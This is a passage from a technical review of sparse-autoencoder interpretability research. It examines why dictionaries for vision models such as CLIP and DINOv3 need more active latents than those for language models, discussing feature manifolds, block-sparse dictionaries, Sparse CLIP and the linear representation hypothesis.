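A continuous concept therefore doesn't have to raise L0. For the three loops, 32 latents with one active do almost as well as 12 latents with six active. Tiling needs many more latents when a concept has several coordinates. A surface with two coordinates needs roughly $32^2 \approx 1{,}000$ latents for the same spacing.

### When tiling crowds out other concepts

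An L1 penalty favours tiling because a point halfway between two perpendicular latents needs a value of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a single latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained ReLU dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. With more latents, the dictionaries divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss fell slightly each time.

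They were concerned that dictionaries would spend latents on common manifolds instead of learning rare concepts. In their model, concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, and training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

They assume that $p_i$ falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common manifolds keep absorbing latents, and the number of concepts the dictionary discovers grows only as

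$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million concepts.

Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when the activation's length also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the dictionaries switched from tiling to spanning, and the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign.

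One likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold. A threshold of about 1.88 keeps the latent inactive for points of length 2 that lie more than 20° from its direction, but also for a point of length 0.5 that lies exactly on its direction. Concepts in real networks probably vary in strength, so spanning, which raises L0, seems more realistic.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. A meaningful share of latents in InceptionV1 had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, as tiling predicts, but few did in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Michaud and colleagues note that the image latents could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty barely discourages. The two sets of dictionaries also used different activation rules, so the contrast is weak evidence of a difference between images and text.

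### Dictionaries made of blocks

If concepts are manifolds, a dictionary should select whole groups of directions. A block-sparse dictionary divides its directions into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each and keeps the $k$ blocks whose values form the longest vectors. Within an active block, all $b$ values can vary freely and can be negative. Ideally, the code minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \,\#\{\,g : z_g \neq 0\,\}$$

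where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ its $b$ values. The penalty counts active blocks, so there is no extra charge for using a second or third direction within a block. A block size of 1 gives an SAE whose latents can also be negative.

Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data containing 128 concepts, half of them curved manifolds, with four concepts active at a time. A single block reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of the concept it matched. For a TopK SAE, the best-fitting latents reproduced about 53%, even though the test allowed as many latents as the concept had dimensions. The data were built to satisfy the block method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold but doesn't show whether they hold in real networks.

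For the last layer of DINOv3, they trained 288 dictionaries and compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation:

$$\underbrace{\log_2 \binom{G}{k}}_{\text{active blocks}} + \text{bits for the values} + \text{bits for the error} + \text{share of the dictionary}$$

The first term explains much of the saving. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary dictionary of the same total size would need 48 active latents out of 12,288, and specifying them would take about 449 bits.

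Blocks of perpendicular directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tested, and the best block size was between 2 and 4. This is good evidence that the directions in DINOv3's activations come in groups. The benefit is less clear for a version with fewer constraints, whose best block size was 1, 2 or 3 depending on the setting. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

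They also conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average. Even when a block had 16 directions, its stable rank, which mainly reflects the strongest directions, stayed near 3. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about 10 for the same blocks in two of the three designs. A typical concept may therefore have a few strong dimensions and several weak ones. That could help explain why the last few points of explained variance require so many active latents.

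Single blocks also corresponded to physical quantities. In rendered scenes with twelve objects, one DINOv3 block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for every orientation of a curve, whereas each neuron or SAE latent covered a narrow range. A control with random noise produced almost none of the second and third loops, so these loops come from the network, not the method.

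In the same study, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested fixed linear classifiers on the result. Classification and segmentation barely got worse until explained variance fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. Dictionary errors may do more damage than rounding, because they can remove particular concepts entirely. Still, some of the latents needed to raise explained variance from 90% to 99% may encode detail that these tasks don't use.

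### Manifolds in language models

Continuous concepts can explain why images might need more active latents than text only if images have more of these concepts, or if image concepts have more dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found many continuous concepts in text. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, activations for dates, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation along these changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, so the model uses this geometry.

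They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold.
- **Shattering:** separate latents cover separate parts, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active together, more than the manifold has dimensions.

On artificial data, capture worked best with about four active latents. When the sparsity setting allowed more, the dictionary moved into dilution, where each manifold activated redundant latents. A high L0 can therefore result from a loose sparsity setting even when the underlying concept is simple.

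Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with target sparsities of 64, 128 and 256, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the latents reproduced. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

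Language dictionaries thus similarly need extra active latents for continuous concepts. If visual concepts had three dimensions and textual ones only one, spanning would triple L0. But the published L0 values for CLIP and GPT-2 differ by a factor of at least six, and many textual concepts clearly have more than one dimension. Dilution could add more active latents in either modality. Continuous concepts may therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

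Fel and colleagues suspect that block-sparse dictionaries suit language less well than images, but they didn't test this. Training these dictionaries on a language model too and comparing the best block sizes would show whether images have larger concepts than language does.

### Does a patch contain more information?

A patch can show parts of several objects, each with its own texture, colour and lighting. A text token comes from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2), and a small number of those entries make up much of any text. At the network's input, a dictionary as wide as Prisma's could give nearly every token its own latent and would need only a few more for position. No dictionary could do this for patches, because they almost never repeat exactly.

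If this hypothesis is right, crowded patches should need more active latents than plain ones, and the gap between images and text should be largest in the first layers, before a language model has added much context to each token.

The most direct support for the hypothesis so far is that central patches have a higher L0, but Joseph and colleagues didn't measure what those patches contained. Smaller patches also have better reconstruction, which fits the hypothesis.

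The results by layer fit this theory less well. Under this theory, the first layers should already be dense, because all of a patch's own content is available from the start. But at similar explained variance, the first MLP's output needed far fewer active latents than the outputs at layers 3 to 5. Much of the density therefore seems to arise as the network processes the patch and mixes in information from other patches. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds.

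Evidence from DINOv2 is mixed. In their earlier study of that encoder, Fel and colleagues call its representations partly dense. During training, the dictionary's directions became more aligned with one another than a model of nearly perpendicular concepts predicts. They also found "Elsewhere" latents, which fire everywhere except on a target object. These add to the L0 of every background patch without describing anything in it. Yet their dictionary needed only eight active latents per token, so most of DINOv2's variance doesn't require a dense code.

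They propose that each token is a sum of mixtures, which would explain the partly dense structure. One mixture might place the token among animals, close to "rabbit", another among colours, close to "brown", and another among textures. Suppose a token is 60% rabbit, 30% hare and 10% cat, and also 80% brown and 20% grey. A dictionary with one latent for each of these reference points needs five active latents to describe two properties, so L0 would overstate the number of properties.

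Attention could produce such mixtures, because each attention head outputs a weighted average and the network adds the heads' outputs together. But language models also use attention, so it doesn't explain why images would need more active latents than text.

No published study appears to have tested the information-density hypothesis directly. One could render scenes in which a single patch contains one, two or four objects, keep the length of the activation vectors fixed, and count the active latents needed to reach the same explained variance. If the hypothesis is right, the count should rise with the number of objects.

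### Sparse codes for natural images

The best-known evidence against these theories long predates vision transformers. Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a dictionary that could reconstruct patches of natural images from a sparse code. Fel and colleagues recount that the method, using only the requirements of reconstruction and sparsity, found small oriented edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex. Natural images therefore have sparse structure, and researchers developed today's sparse dictionaries from this line of work.

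This result rules out the simplest claim, that images have no sparse description. It says little about transformer activations, because Olshausen and Field's dictionary described pixels. The first step of a vision transformer is linear, so if a patch is $x = Dz$ with a sparse code $z$, its embedding is

$$Ex = (ED)\,z$$

and the same sparse code works with new directions $ED$. After that, attention mixes patches and the MLPs apply nonlinear functions. An activation may then represent "the ear of a rabbit facing left", and no theorem guarantees that a sparse sum of edges becomes a sparse sum of such concepts.

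A sparse pixel code can also contain many active edges when a patch is large or detailed. It is still sparse in the sense that most of the dictionary is inactive. The same is true of Prisma's dictionaries, where 500 active latents out of 49,152 is about 1%.

Later work on natural images also supports the use of blocks. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer learned groups of filters instead of single ones, and a group's combined strength indicated a pattern regardless of its exact position. Block-sparse dictionaries have the same structure, but they keep the individual values within each group, which encode the position that the older models discarded.

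### Training CLIP to be sparse

CLIP's training doesn't favor sparse embeddings. Its loss depends only on the angles between image and text embeddings, so rotating both sets together doesn't change the loss. Such a rotation can turn a vector with a few non-zero entries into one with no zero entries.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) removed this freedom by applying a ReLU to the final embedding and widening it 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. When all entries are non-negative, two embeddings can have zero similarity only if they share no active dimensions. Training pushes mismatched pairs apart, so it encourages embeddings with few active dimensions even without a sparsity penalty.

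In small experiments, both changes were necessary for good results. Without the ReLU, every dimension stayed active however wide the embedding was. Using the ReLU without widening the embedding lowered accuracy. An L1 penalty or a TopK rule made the code sparse from the start of training and led to lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. Qin and colleagues also reduced L0 by lowering the cap on the factor that multiplies CLIP's similarities, but accuracy dropped substantially at a cap of 20.

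They then trained full-size versions of ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with caps of 50 and 40. Retrieval here means finding the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, on the first attempt.

| Measure | Dense CLIP | Sparse, cap of 50 | Sparse, cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dimensions (%) | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Active dimensions per ImageNet image | 768 | about 469 | about 344 |
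| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average accuracy, six general datasets (%) | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Classifying marked objects (%) | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption (%) | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image (%) | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity hardly affects classification, but retrieval worsens as the code gets sparser. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly encode an image's main subject, while captions in the retrieval test often mention several things. If so, some of the density in ordinary CLIP comes from representing secondary content, as the information-density hypothesis would predict. The lower cap changes the training loss as well as the sparsity, so it could also harm retrieval in some other way.

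These results show that CLIP can classify images well without a dense final embedding, so the density is partly a result of how CLIP is usually trained. They don't show this for patch tokens, because Qin and colleagues imposed sparsity only on the final embedding, and the residual stream underneath could be as dense as before. The wider output layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and they leave open whether the extra parameters help preserve accuracy. Even 344 to 469 active dimensions is a large number, in the same range as the patch-token counts that started the debate.

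Training identical SAEs on the patch tokens of the sparse and dense models would show whether the effect also appears earlier in the network. The sparse model also allows an unusually fair comparison of images with text. Both encoders use the same 55,296 dimensions, so one could simply count how many are active for images and for captions.

### Objections to independent linear latents

All these explanations treat L0 as a measure of what an activation contains. This is valid only if activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* collects evidence against each part of this assumption. Related concepts can form hierarchies, days of the week form a circle, and one network trained on a simple copying task stored information that no linear readout could recover. Much of this evidence comes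 from language models, so the problem also applies to text dictionaries.

Concepts also tend to occur together, as beaks and feathers do. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out that classical proofs about recovering the true dictionary usually assume independent codes. They measure the interaction between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

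where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values when they are. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 that are both active on 1% of tokens, with an average product of 4, have an interaction of 0.02. With a similarity of only 0.1 but joint activity on 40% of tokens, the interaction is 0.16, eight times as large. Dictionaries trained on the language model Pythia-160M mainly reduced the overlap between latents that were active together, and similar patterns appeared on images of handwritten digits.

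This complicates comparisons of L0. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a dictionary can merge them into one latent and lower L0 without making the activation simpler. Tiling can also lower L0, while dilution raises it. A difference in L0 between images and text could therefore reflect how often concepts occur together in each, even if their activations contain the same number of concepts.

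Recent work also supports the linear model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the most efficient dictionary is unique. Any exact dictionary with fewer latents must use at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. A dictionary that is too narrow for the number of visual concepts could therefore have a high L0 even though a wider one would be sparse.

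Their theory predicts that wider dictionaries keep the common features of narrower ones and add rarer ones. They tested this on two text embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents reappeared in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that much of a text embedding has stable linear structure, though the features that did not reappear could reflect other kinds of structure.

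Peng and colleagues tested only text. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a very stable group of frequently used latents in SigLIP2, which fits the theory, but they compared random seeds at one width. Repeating the width test on CLIP or DINO patch tokens would show whether image features persist in the same way. If they persisted much less often, with equally good training and reconstruction, that would suggest linear latents suit images less well than text.
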